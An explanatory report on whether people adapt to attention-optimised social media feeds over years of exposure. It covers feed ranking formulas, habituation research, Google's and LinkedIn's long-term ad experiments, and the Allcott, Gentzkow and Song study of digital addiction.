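# Do People Adapt to Attention-Optimised Feeds over Years of Exposure?

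## What it means to adapt to an optimised feed

An optimised feed is a stream of posts or videos that software chooses and orders, using models trained to predict and increase how much users watch, click or return. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X all run such feeds. Facebook has more than three billion monthly users, according to *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in an antitrust case against Facebook's owner. Many people have now used optimised feeds for over a decade, and researchers disagree about how this long exposure affects them. People may become less responsive, much as they stop hearing a ticking clock or learn to see through a sales pitch. Or the companies may improve their feeds at least as fast as users adapt.

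Attention capture means drawing or holding someone's attention beyond what they would choose on reflection. Not all use of an app is capture, because a person can spend an hour a day on it and, on reflection, want to spend that much time.

### How the feed picks the next post

When a user opens the app, the system first gathers candidate posts. In the published code of X's For You feed (X, 2026), these come from two pools: recent posts by accounts the user follows, and posts by strangers that resemble what the user has responded to before. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, blocked accounts and anything the user has already seen. In *Baseline and Incremental*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), engineers at Instagram's owner, Meta, report that Instagram's last stage of ranking has a few hundred candidates per request.

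Next, a model estimates how likely this user is to take each of several actions on each candidate. X's model covers fifteen, including liking, replying, sharing, lingering on a post and blocking its author. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, lists others, such as how long a user will stay in short videos after tapping on one. Arvind Narayanan explains in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that the estimates are based mostly on how similar users have responded to similar posts. He calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos.

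A formula then combines the estimates into one number:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action (or a predicted amount, such as seconds watched), and each w is the weight that the company attaches to that action. Signs of displeasure, such as blocking or reporting, carry negative weights. The system sorts the posts by score, with some adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen. Here are three posts with invented numbers:

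| Post | Like (weight 1) | Comment (weight 5) | Watch or read to the end (weight 2) | Hide (weight −10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's cooking video | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 1.23 |
| Angry political post | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.69 |

The cooking video ranks first and the friend's photo last, although the photo is by far the post the user is most likely to like. If the company raises the weight on comments from 5 to 15, the scores become 1.33, 1.80 and 1.09, and the political post moves to the top even though the user has not changed.

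The user's responses to the list become new training data. LinkedIn trains its established ranking model on three weeks of feed data and then updates it daily, according to *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026). Suppose our user skips several cooking videos after a second or two. The estimated chance of watching one to the end falls from 0.60 to 0.35. Under the original weights, the video's score falls to 0.73, and the political post takes first place. Boredom with one kind of post does not necessarily make the feed as a whole less engaging, because the system responds by showing something else. The strength of this response varies by platform. *Uncovering the Interaction Equation* (Habib, Stoldt and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which likes and viewing shifted YouTube's homepage most, Reddit's depended almost entirely on which communities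 a user had joined, and X's changed only slightly or moderately whatever the user did.

Companies also adjust the weights. Chen and colleagues describe tuning Instagram's weights in live experiments against a few headline metrics, and they report that their method raised sessions and daily active users across Meta's apps. Neither measure distinguishes visits users would endorse from visits they regret.

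### From friends' posts to strangers' videos

Early social media mostly showed people posts from their friends and the accounts they had chosen, newest first. By 2010 Facebook was ranking posts with a hand-written formula, EdgeRank, which combined the viewer's closeness to the poster with the post's type and age. Machine learning later replaced it. YouTube switched its target from clicks to watch time in 2012, after optimising for clicks had filled the site with misleading thumbnails. Twitter, now X, kept its feed in time order until 2016.

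The bigger change came with short video. TikTok, which reached the United States in 2018, built its main feed around predicted interest instead of friendship. Meta copied the format as Reels, on Instagram in 2020 and on Facebook in 2021. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that by January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends. Most of the rest went to short videos that an algorithm had picked from strangers' accounts. Someone who has used Facebook since 2008 has therefore used several different products, which makes it harder to say how that person has responded to Facebook over the years.

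### Four changes that people call adapting

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, and the response can return after a pause or a change of stimulus. In a feed's logs, it would look like one user watching a little less of each successive video of the same type, then watching as much as before after a fortnight away or when a new format arrives. Without that recovery, the decline could equally be a lasting change of taste.

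Learned resistance is a lasting ability, gained through experience, to notice, discount or avoid attempts to capture attention or persuade. A user who has learned to recognise captions that withhold the ending would still skip them after a month offline, and would skip them on an app they had never opened before. To detect this, researchers could give experienced and inexperienced users the same unfamiliar feed and see who stops sooner. The groups would need to be well matched, though, since people who have stayed on feeds for ten years probably differed from everyone else before they started.

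People can also limit their use deliberately while responding to the feed itself as strongly as before. They set timers, delete an app from their phone while keeping it on a laptop, or switch Instagram to its "Following" view, which drops personalised selection and ordering. Sessions would become fewer or shorter from a particular date, while the response to each post stayed the same, and use would return to old levels if the limit lapsed. *Habits and the electronic herd* (Anderson and Wood, 2020), a review of research on habit, argues that habitual users can go on checking an app automatically while wishing they used it less. A survey in which people say they are tired of their feeds is therefore weak evidence that any of them have adapted.

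Quitting is the easiest change to see, because the account becomes inactive, but perhaps the hardest to interpret. One person quits because the feed has become dull, and another because it is so absorbing that abstaining is the only limit that holds. The first case suggests that capture has weakened and the second that it has not, yet they look identical in the logs. Either person may also have moved the same hours to a rival app, so one company's records cannot show whether someone has given up feeds or switched to another.

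Continual improvement of the feed can hide the first two changes. If a user's responsiveness falls by a fifth while the feed's pull rises by a quarter, time spent stays the same, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. So a user whose time spent is flat may have adapted a good deal or not at all.

### Person, generation, society

A person adapts when they respond differently after years of exposure, which only repeated measurements of the same person can show. A generation adapts when people born later respond differently from how earlier-born people did at the same age, even if no individual changes. A society adapts through its rules, norms and tools, as when a school bans phones, a legislature restricts a design, or friends come to think it rude to scroll at dinner. Feeds could then capture less attention even if everyone remained as susceptible as before.

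The levels can also move in different directions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that social norms had turned against public posting and that people now prefer to share through private messages. That is a change in how a society uses these apps, but people's viewing still moved further into optimised feeds. In the two years to January 2025, the share of Americans' time spent on Reels more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram.

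### Why a fall in average use proves none of this

If average daily time on an app drops, the first thing to check is who left, because the average can change even when the remaining users' habits don't. Suppose two of ten users watch for 180 minutes a day and the other eight watch for 30, so the average is 60. If one heavy user quits, the average falls to about 47. If five light users quit instead, it rises to 90.

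Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Averaging Gone Wrong*, found this distortion in Reddit posts from 2007 to 2014. Less active users left early, and those who stayed longest had posted more from the start. As a result, average monthly posts per active user rose with time on the site, which could be mistaken for growing involvement. Average comment length fell over time across the site, but within each yearly intake of users it rose steadily after an initial drop. The overall average fell because newcomers, who wrote shorter comments, were joining in growing numbers. Posting on Reddit is very different from scrolling through videos, but the same distortion can affect any average over a changing group of people.

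Platforms change as well. Longtime Facebook users have friend lists full of people they once knew, so posts from friends have become less interesting to them. A user may therefore spend less time on those posts without having developed any resistance to the feed.

A third difficulty is separating the effects of age, calendar year and year of birth, which demographers call age, period and cohort effects. This would be hard even with a complete record of who used what, and for how long. Use may vary with age because teenagers have more free time than parents, with calendar year because of a pandemic or a new app, and with year of birth because some people had a smartphone at eleven and others at forty. Birth year equals calendar year minus age, so a steady trend in one of the three can look like steady trends in the other two.

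Imagine data in which people use feeds for two minutes a day less with each year they age, while calendar year and birth year make no difference. Exactly the same numbers would appear if age made no difference, each calendar year took two minutes off everybody's use, and each later birth year started two minutes higher. The first account is about growing up. On the second, the whole population is becoming harder to hold while each new generation is easier to hold than the last. In general, an analyst can add any amount s to the yearly effect of age, subtract s from that of the calendar year and add s to that of birth year, and the predictions do not move:

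s × age − s × year + s × (year − age) = 0

More data of the same kind cannot fully separate the effects of age, period and cohort. *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* (2025) explains that analysts can separate the bends and jumps in the three effects, such as a sudden leap in use at every age in 2020, but not the steady slopes. Gradual adaptation over many years would appear mostly as a slope. Statistical models get past the problem by adding assumptions, as *Mixed Signals in Child and Adolescent Mental Health and Well‐Being Indicators* (2023) notes in a discussion of social media and young people, so their answers depend on whether those assumptions are right.

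A US Surgeon General's report cited a rise in the time Americans spent alone between 2003 and 2020 as evidence of growing isolation. *In-person social isolation in the age of smartphones* (2025) objects that the rise mixes the effects of age, birth year and calendar period, so some of it may come from the ages and birth years of the people in the data.

Following the same people for years deals with the first difficulty if researchers keep track of those who quit. It does not deal with the third, because each year adds one to a person's age, the calendar year and their years of exposure at the same time. Experiments that randomly assign who keeps the feed do better, since the groups then match on age and birth year, but most last no more than a few weeks.

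### Four views

There are four competing views of what long exposure does. The first is that people learn to tune out, so any given kind of feed or appeal affects them less with experience. The second is that feeds improve faster than people adapt, because companies continually retrain and redesign them while human attention changes slowly. The third is that there is little for people to resist, since most use feeds roughly as much as they would choose to. The fourth is that individuals remain as susceptible as before, but societies adapt by developing norms, laws and tools that protect them.

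## The view that people learn to tune out

On the first view, people who use a feed for years learn which parts are worth their attention and respond less and less to the rest. The idea has roots in psychology, where researchers have studied how animals and people stop reacting to repeated stimuli since the early twentieth century. Several large companies have since measured similar changes in their own users through randomised experiments that could affect revenue.

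### How repetition weakens a response

Habituation occurs in people and in worms with a few hundred neurons. Catharine Rankin and colleagues revised the standard list of its features in 2009, and *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019) quotes all ten. The table paraphrases them and adds invented examples from phone notifications.

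| Feature of habituation | What it might look like on a phone |
|---|---|
| The response falls with repetition, often steeply at first, and then levels off | A user opens nearly every notification in the first week and about a third from the second month on |
| It recovers at least partly when the stimulus stops for a while | After a fortnight without notifications, the user opens most of them again |
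| After several rounds of decline and recovery, the decline becomes faster or deeper | After each holiday, the user loses interest sooner |
| More frequent stimulation brings a faster or deeper decline | Twenty notifications a day lose their pull sooner than two |
| Weak stimuli fade faster, and very intense ones may not fade at all | The user stops noticing a silent banner long before a ringing phone |
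| Repetition still has effects after the response has levelled off | A user who has ignored an alert for a year takes longer to notice it again after a break |
| The decline is partly specific to the stimulus | The user ignores "someone liked your photo" but still opens a message |
| A different stimulus can revive the response to the old one | One surprising alert makes the user look at the routine ones again |
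| That revival weakens with repetition | The tenth surprising alert does less |
| Some of the effects last for hours, days or weeks | The user starts Tuesday less responsive than Monday |

Specificity lets researchers tell habituation from fatigue, since a tired person responds less to everything.

Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues reproduce all ten features with a model by the psychologist Allan Wagner. It treats the mental representation of a stimulus as a large set of elements, each of which is inactive, active or temporarily unable to respond. In their simulations, a stimulus activates 80% of the inactive elements. At each later moment, 10% of the active elements become unresponsive, and 2% of the unresponsive ones return to the inactive state. Because elements drop out much faster than they recover, about half are still unavailable when the same stimulus returns 32 moments later, and the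 response peaks at roughly half its first height.

That decline passes with time, but the surroundings produce a longer-lasting one. On this account, after many repetitions, the place where the stimulus usually appears is enough to make people expect it. Some elements then become unresponsive before the stimulus arrives, so people react less to it.

Massimo Turatto, a psychologist at the University of Trento, has studied how people learn to tune out sudden distractions. In Dissegna, Betteto and colleagues (2025), *The dual impact of irrelevant visual onsets*, he and his co-authors asked people to judge which way a small striped patch in the middle of a screen was tilted. On some trials, an irrelevant white disk flashed elsewhere on the screen a tenth of a second before the patch appeared. At first, the disk drew people's attention and slowed their answers. When it appeared on one trial in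 five, it slowed them by 35 milliseconds in the first hundred trials and by 9 in the fourth hundred. When it appeared on four trials in five, it slowed them by 28 milliseconds over the first five trials, and the delay disappeared within ten trials.

People in the second condition later became about 10 milliseconds faster when the disk appeared than when it did not. They had started to use the disk as a cue to when the patch was coming, and a further experiment with less predictable timing confirmed this. But the rare disk still slowed people a little at the end of the session. A company that wants its interruptions to keep working has reason to make them rare and hard to predict.

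People who learn to ignore a distraction in one setting may be distracted by it again in another. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, describe a study in which people learned to ignore flashes that appeared over a photograph, such as a countryside landscape. The next day, they still ignored the flashes if they saw the same photograph, but were distracted again if they saw a different one, such as an industrial landscape. In a related study, one group spent the second day doing the task without any flashes, and on the third day the flashes distracted them again. People who had taken the second day off still ignored the flashes. Dissegna and colleagues call the human evidence "rather scant", and two studies that measured skin conductance, a sign of arousal, found no effect of context. If the effect holds for phones, people may have to relearn what to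 ignore when an app is redesigned or when they use a rival app.

The best-known example from the web is banner blindness, people's tendency to overlook banner ads even when they are large and bright. Several of the studies reviewed in *Text Advertising Blindness* found that people look less at ads outside the main content of a page. *The Pervasiveness of Text Advertising Blindness* describes how people searching a page for information also tend to skip the top and right-hand side, where text ads usually sit. Users who skip a whole area will miss anything useful there too. Advertisers can easily get around the habit by moving ads into the content, as social media feeds do by placing ads between posts in much the same format.

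### Google's search-ad experiments

Studies of banner blindness show that people ignore ads, but not how much of this they learned through exposure. Google's search advertising team found a way to measure that. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) report the findings in *Focus on the Long-Term* and explain the method in a companion post, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*.

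Like most online companies, Google tries out changes with A/B tests. It shows a new version, B, to one random group of users and the current version, A, to another, and compares them for a few days or weeks. Such a test measures the immediate effect of B but ends before people have time to change their behaviour in response. The long-term effect can even be the opposite of the early one. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, a Microsoft paper, gives the example of a search engine whose results get worse. People search more at first but later abandon it.

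Running the test for several months is not enough, because the immediate effect of B drifts over that time with the seasons and with other changes engineers make to the system. This drift can easily be larger than the learning. Hohnhold and colleagues found it "basically impossible" to correct for the drift with statistical models, so they changed the experiment's design.

They first added a post-period. After the groups had spent months on different versions, Google showed both of them the same one, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from what they had seen before. The team also compared the groups on identical pages before the test began, to check that they had started out alike.

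A post-period can measure learning only after the test ends. To follow the learning as it happened, the team added another group that also saw B, but they redrew this group every day from a large pool of users who otherwise saw A. On any given day, one group had been seeing B for weeks and the other was practically new to it. The difference between them measured the effect of experience, because a holiday or a system update would affect both groups alike. Google tracked browsers by cookies, small identifying files, so the team called this the cookie cookie-day comparison.

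As an example with invented numbers, suppose Google raises the number of ads on each search page from two to three. *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the research, explains that showing more ads lowers their average quality, because Google has to use more of the available ads, including worse ones. With two ads, users click on 5% of the ads they see, or 10 clicks per 100 searches. With three, users who are new to the change click on 4%, or 12 clicks (100 × 3 × 0.04), so a short test would show a 20% gain in clicks.

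Experience then lowers the click rate along an exponential curve, the shape that Google's team observed:

learned change after d days = a × (1 − e^(−d/T))

Here a is the change that users eventually reach, and T is the number of days they take to get 63% of the way there. The table uses a = −20% and T = 50 days.

| Day | Click rate, group redrawn daily | Click rate, long-exposed group | Learned change | Clicks per 100 searches, long-exposed group |
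|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00% | 4.00% | 0% | 12.0 |
| 28 | 4.00% | 3.66% | −8.6% | 11.0 |
| 90 | 4.00% | 3.33% | −16.7% | 10.0 |
| Eventually | 4.00% | 3.20% | −20.0% | 9.6 |

After four weeks, the third ad still appears to produce a 10% gain. After three months the gain has disappeared, and eventually Google gets fewer clicks than it did with two ads.

Comparing the long-exposed group with the redrawn group keeps seasonal changes from distorting this result. If a holiday cut everyone's clicking by a tenth on day 28, the redrawn group would click on 3.60% of ads and the long-exposed group on 3.29%, and the ratio between them would still show a learned fall of 8.6%. A post-period starting after day 90 would also show a learned fall. Both groups would then see the same pages with two ads, but the control group would click on 5.00% of the ads and the long-exposed group on 4.17%.

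Google's team followed ten real changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, and exponential curves with a single shared learning rate fitted the data reasonably well. Users could become less inclined to click on ads, which the team called ads blindness, or more inclined, which they called ads sightedness, depending on how relevant the ads they had previously seen or clicked on were and how good the pages behind them were.

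Google changed its products because of these findings. In 2011 it altered its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after clicking. Over two years it also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half, which the team says was good for both users and the business.

This is strong evidence that exposure changes people. Google assigned the groups at random and then compared them on identical pages, and it trusted the result enough to halve its mobile ads. One possible weakness is that people who clear their cookies disappear from the experiment. The team replies that ad quality reliably predicted the changes, and that there is no obvious reason for it to predict a bias in which browsers remain.

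The learning in these experiments was also limited. Each curve levelled off, so users became less responsive to a given ad load but not immune to it. Better ads won their attention back, so users seem to have been updating their estimate of whether ads were worth looking at, more than building up a lasting resistance. The figures describe whole groups, so a few users who gave up on ads entirely would look the same as many who clicked slightly less. Most of the studies lasted about three months. The team also found responses to interface changes much harder to model, and much of the change in feeds over the past decade has been to their interfaces.

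### Ads and notifications in social apps

LinkedIn used a version of Google's design in its feed. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, varied the minimum gap between ads in the mobile app from three to nine, where the usual gap was six. About a million members got each setting all the time. A comparison pool of about 50 million members had a 0.42% chance of getting the test setting and otherwise had the usual gap.

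Over three months, LinkedIn members who always saw closely spaced ads became less likely to click on them than members who saw that spacing only occasionally. Members who always saw widely spaced ads became more likely to click. LinkedIn kept ad quality the same across groups, so here the quantity of ads alone changed people's behaviour.

The learned effect was much smaller than the immediate one, though most of it was still growing when the team reported. Three months is also short compared with the more than nine years that Facebook has withheld ads from a small random group of its users.

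LinkedIn's daily users hardly changed after their initial reaction, despite months of further exposure. People who had not visited for a month took longer to change, and the less active members showed the largest long-term effects. Yan and colleagues conclude that active members learn and settle quickly. But this comparison of members on a test setting with members on the usual one mixes immediate and learned effects. The results for daily users would look the same if they clicked less on closely spaced ads from the start and learned nothing afterwards.

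Members' responses to ordinary posts matter more for the question of capture. Closely spaced ads reduced the number of interactions with the feed, but this reduction did not measurably grow or shrink over the three months, even as people went on learning about the ads. Among the engagement measures, only the number of people who interacted at all kept changing, probably because of the less active members.

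Facebook's analysts saw a slower change when they cut notifications. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post that quotes their account, describes an experiment in which some users received only the few notifications that seemed most relevant to them. Visits fell at first, and an ordinary short test would have led the company to abandon the idea. But the analysts ran the experiment for a year, and visits gradually recovered in full. By the end, people with fewer notifications were using Facebook more than the others.

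According to the analysts, less disruption led people to open the app more of their own accord. The blogger adds that people who receive too many notifications become frustrated and pay less attention to them. Both accounts fit the view that people tune out, since the extra notifications were achieving less than the early figures suggested. But the people who received fewer notifications ended up spending more time on Facebook, so tuning out notifications is quite different from resisting Facebook itself.

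Meta (2022) similarly reported that Instagram could send substantially fewer notifications without losing engagement, by choosing those most likely to change what the user did. In *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025), the company described a system that makes notifications more varied and reported higher engagement from fewer of them. Because habituation is partly specific to the stimulus, a psychologist would recommend variety to someone trying to prevent it.

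### Learning to recognise a persuasion attempt

People can also resist persuasion because they know that someone is trying to persuade them, which habituation doesn't require. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, proposed that people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and use that knowledge to cope with persuasion attempts. *Persuasion and attitude change*, a set of teaching notes, lists beliefs about what marketers want, which tactics they use, how those tactics act on the mind, and whether they are effective and fair. People also have beliefs about their own goals in the encounter. A new shopper may read "only two left" as information about stock, while an experienced one sees a sales technique and discounts it.

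Knowledge of this kind could support learned resistance, but only if it comes to mind at the right moment. The teaching notes cite Campbell and Kirmani (2000), who found that whether people suspect a persuasive motive depends on how readily the idea occurs to them and how much mental capacity they have to spare.

Children are a useful test case because they acquire this knowledge over a few years. Most can tell commercials from programmes by about the age of eight. At about ten, they get noticeably better at understanding that advertisers are trying to change what they want as well as sell them something. If this knowledge protects people, children who have more of it should be less affected by advertising.

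Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg surveyed 296 Dutch children aged eight to twelve for *Do children's cognitive advertising defenses reduce their desire for advertised products?* (2009). They estimated how much television advertising each child saw and asked how often the child wanted advertised products such as toys, ringtones and computer games after seeing the adverts. The children also watched commercials and clips from programmes, said which were which, and answered questions about what the commercials were for.

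Children who saw more advertising wanted the advertised products more often, and exposure accounted for about 10% of the differences between children. The link was just as strong among children who were better at recognising commercials or who understood that commercials are meant to sell. It was weaker among children who understood that commercials are meant to change what they want, but only from the age of ten. Among younger children, that understanding went with a stronger link. Rozendaal and colleagues suggest that knowing more about advertising may make a commercial easier to take in, and that children under ten do not yet use what they know to argue against it.

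The study is weaker evidence than it first appears that knowledge does not protect children. It surveyed them only once, so it cannot show that advertising caused the desires or that understanding changed them. The average child identified 5.5 of the six clips correctly, which left little variation in recognition for detecting an effect. The questions on persuasive intent were also few and not very consistent with one another, and noisy measures tend to hide real relationships. Still, the older children's results suggest that a deeper understanding of persuasion can help where spotting an ad does not.

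Knowing about advertising and using that knowledge are different skills. According to a summary published by CCAM in *Announcement dissertation defence Esther Rozendaal* (2011), Rozendaal's thesis concluded that children need help using what they know about advertising as a defence, as well as being taught about it. Inoculation, which exposes people to weakened examples of manipulation, and phishing drills rest on a similar hope that practice will make people suspicious in time. Rozendaal and colleagues point out that most adults admit advertising can seduce them even when they see what it is doing. People scrolling through short videos may find it even harder to use what they know, since they have a few seconds for each video and little reason to stop and think.

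### Do people tune out what they enjoy?

Banners, search ads and routine notifications are easy to recognise, and most are of little value to the viewer. People may be good at ignoring them but no better than before at putting down a phone full of videos they like. LinkedIn's results suggest this, since its members kept adjusting to the ads but showed no similar change in how much they interacted with posts.

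People also tune out signals that they ought to heed. If a web browser shows the same security warning before dozens of harmless pages, a user may click straight through the one warning that matters. The warning is frequent, looks identical each time and has no visible consequences, which are ideal conditions for habituation. Dissegna and colleagues describe a theory by the psychologists Hall and Rodríguez that a stimulus loses its effect because nothing follows from it. If the theory is right, people learn to ignore signals that had no consequences in the past, even when they would be better off heeding them.

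An entertaining video does have a consequence, because the viewer enjoys it. On the same theory, people should tune it out more slowly than an empty warning. Defenders of the first view can answer that rewards lose their effect too. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes an experiment in which rats worked to switch on a light at the front of their cage. Their effort dropped sharply within half an hour. When the researchers then moved the light to the back, the rats worked harder than they had at the start.

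This answer helps the first view less than it seems to, because the rats recovered when the stimulus changed, and an optimised feed also changes the stimulus when a user loses interest. Users might still respond less over time to whatever the videos have in common, such as the short format, the captions that promise a surprise at the end or the act of swiping.

A company could use Google's design to test whether people learn to tune out the feed itself. It would keep one group on its optimised feed for a year and a much larger pool on a chronological feed. Each day it would draw a few new people from the pool and give them the optimised feed for that day only. If people do learn to tune it out, those with a year's experience would stop scrolling sooner than the newcomers.

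## The view that feeds improve faster than people adapt

Even if such a test showed that people with a year's experience stop scrolling sooner than newcomers, the company could still get people to scroll for longer each year by improving the feed faster than they tired of it. People who hold this view accept that users habituate to banner ads and learn to spot sales tactics, but they think a feed changes too quickly for much resistance to build up. They also think regular use forms habits that make the next visit harder to skip. They can point to Meta's own figures, which show that people are spending more time on its apps.

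### A stimulus that keeps changing

In the laboratory experiments on habituation, people saw the same white disk repeatedly, but a feed rarely shows anyone the same video twice. To illustrate how much this could matter with invented numbers, suppose each cooking video lowers a user's interest in cooking videos by 10%, and that interest recovers 5% of the loss each time the user watches something else. Suppose the same is true of every other kind of video.

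| Feed | Interest in the next video, compared with the first |
|---|---|
| Cooking videos only | 12% after twenty videos, and still falling |
| Three kinds in rotation | Settles at about 52% |
| Ten kinds in rotation | Settles at about 85% |

The user tires of each kind at the same rate in all three feeds. The third feed holds attention better because interest has time to recover between showings.

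A real feed rotates videos and also drops the kinds that a user has started to skip. Its models improve with data from every user, while each user learns only from their own scrolling.

Meta has been showing people newer posts. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief financial officer Susan Li told investors that over half of the recommended posts in Instagram's main feed were less than a day old, a share that had more than doubled in a year. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), she said that Facebook was showing twice as many Reels on the day they were published as it had at the start of that year. She also said that Instagram would start showing each person a broader set of topics, as Facebook already did.

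A large language model now labels every public post in Instagram's feed and Reels by features such as topic and tone. With these finer labels, the system may detect that a user is tired of angry political videos but still likes calm ones.

Until recently, a feed could only choose from what people had uploaded. While promoting Meta's AI spending to investors in July 2026, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, predicted that the company's image and video generators would add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content". If he is right, a user with narrow tastes will be much less likely to run out of new things to watch.

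Variety would not help, though, if people tire of the short-video format itself. The company would then need a new format, and new formats arrive much less often than new videos.

### A model of habit and temptation

Even if variety stops people from tuning out, it does not explain why they would watch more than they want to. *Digital Addiction*, a 2021 working paper by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that the *American Economic Review* published in 2022, offers an explanation. It defines addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using something today makes people want it more tomorrow, and self-control problems, in which people use more than they would have chosen in advance. Use caused by self-control problems is close to attention capture as this report defines it.

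Their model divides time into periods, which last three weeks in the experiment. Past use builds up a habit stock:

next period's habit stock = ρ × (this period's habit stock + this period's use)

sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ)

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of this period's habit stock and use that carries over into the next period's habit stock. If ρ is 0.3, 30% of each carries over.

When people plan ahead, they value x hours of use a day at:

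u = (η/2)x² + ζxs + φs + (ξ − p)x

- ξ is how much the person likes the apps to begin with.
- p is the price of an hour, which is normally zero.
- η is negative, so each extra hour is worth less than the one before.
- ζ is how much the habit stock raises the value of another hour.
- φ is any direct good or harm that the habit does, which the experiment could not measure.

When the moment comes, people choose as if the value were u + γx. The extra γ for each hour is temptation. It affects what people do but is not part of what they wanted when they planned. Someone who gives no thought to how today's use will affect later habits then chooses:

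x = (ξ + ζs + γ − p) / (−η)

Use therefore rises with liking, habit and temptation, and falls with price.

In the model, people may also underestimate how tempted they will be. They may have what economists call projection bias, which here means knowing that habits form but acting as if they don't.

### Paying people to use their phones less

Allcott and colleagues ran their experiment in the United States from March to July 2020. They recruited adults through ads on Facebook and Instagram that did not mention phone use, and asked them to install an Android app that recorded screen time. The analysis covers the 1,933 people who completed the study. They were spending an average of 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

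The researchers offered a random quarter of participants $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use of these apps over 20 days, up to $150. This works out at $2.50 for each hour not spent on the apps. They announced the offer three weeks before it began, which let them see whether people would prepare for it.

Separately, they gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day. Once people reached it, some could extend it immediately, some had to wait 2 to 20 minutes, and others could not extend it at all.

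| Period | Effect of the payments on daily use |
|---|---|
| Three weeks before the payments, after the announcement | −5 minutes |
| Three weeks with payments | −56 minutes (39%) |
| First three weeks after | −19 minutes |
| Next three weeks | −12 minutes |

About a third of the reduction lasted into the first three weeks after the payments stopped, and about a fifth into the next three. This is the evidence for habit formation, since people who had used the apps less later wanted them less. Allcott and colleagues note that other processes could produce the same pattern. For example, friendships on an app may fade when people neglect them, leaving less to come back to.

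Participants predicted all this quite well. Before the payments started, they expected to cut their use by 52 minutes, and they correctly expected some of the reduction to last. Yet they mostly ignored the habit when deciding how much to cut down beforehand. Cutting down early would have weakened the habit and made the paid weeks easier, but their early reduction was only about 12% of what the model predicts for people who take full account of habit.

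People who received neither the payments nor the limits also underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. They did so in every survey, even though each survey began by showing them how much they had been using the apps. The error is small, and three surveys over a few weeks leave little time for learning.

The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. In the final weeks, 78% of the people who had the tool were still using limits that would have restricted their earlier use. They were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which people who trusted themselves to stop would have no reason to do. But about half of the time saved went to other apps on the same phone.

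### Where the 31% comes from

The researchers used these results to estimate how much people would use the apps without temptation. The main steps need only a few numbers.

1. *How fast habit fades.* The model implies that ρ = 12/19 − 19/56, or about 0.29. The paper's figure, from unrounded data, is 0.30.
2. *How use responds to money.* A price of $2.50 an hour cut daily use by 56 minutes, or 0.93 hours. So it takes about $2.68 an hour to cut daily use by one hour.
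3. *How strong temptation is.* The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes, or about 0.4 hours, in their first three weeks. If the limits removed all temptation, then temptation had the same effect as a subsidy of 0.405 × $2.68, or about $1.09 an hour.
4. *How habit adds to it.* When someone uses the apps for an extra minute every day, the habit stock grows, and the estimates imply that this eventually adds another 0.49 minutes. Those 0.49 minutes add 0.24 more, and so on.

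The total effect of temptation is therefore:

24.3 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) = 24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

This is 31% of the 153 minutes that people were spending at the start.

Allcott and colleagues based their 31% estimate on cautious assumptions. If the limits removed only part of the temptation, the true figure is higher. The estimate also rises when they reweight the sample to look more like the US adult population. However, their model predicts that the effect of the limits should grow as the habit weakens, and it shrank slightly instead. The researchers suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits, or that habit may respond differently to limits than to payments. The study also took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, and because it included web browsers, 31% is not an estimate for optimised feeds alone.

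Participants varied widely around the average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They also warn that short video has grown greatly since 2020, so both the amount and the kind of overuse may have changed.

The experiment provides only indirect evidence about long exposure. All the participants were existing users, many of whom had probably used Facebook for years, yet temptation still accounted for a large part of their use. That counts against the idea that experience alone teaches people self-control. But the study did not compare them with new users, so it cannot rule out that they found the apps even harder to resist when they first joined.

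In the model, the habit also builds up over months, not years. By its estimates, the effect of the payments would have shrunk to about 5 minutes a day within three months of their ending. A new user's habit would level off just as quickly, then stay level unless something else changed. The experiment gives a reason why long-time users remain captured, but does not suggest that an unchanged feed would capture them more each year.

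### Why longer sessions are hard to interpret

A company could try to avoid capturing people by giving them only what they want, which it would usually infer from what they click and watch. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that this evidence is unreliable even for a company that cares only about its users' welfare.

They compare the company to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping the host will take it away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, a refill would probably be welcome, though the bowl would look just as empty.

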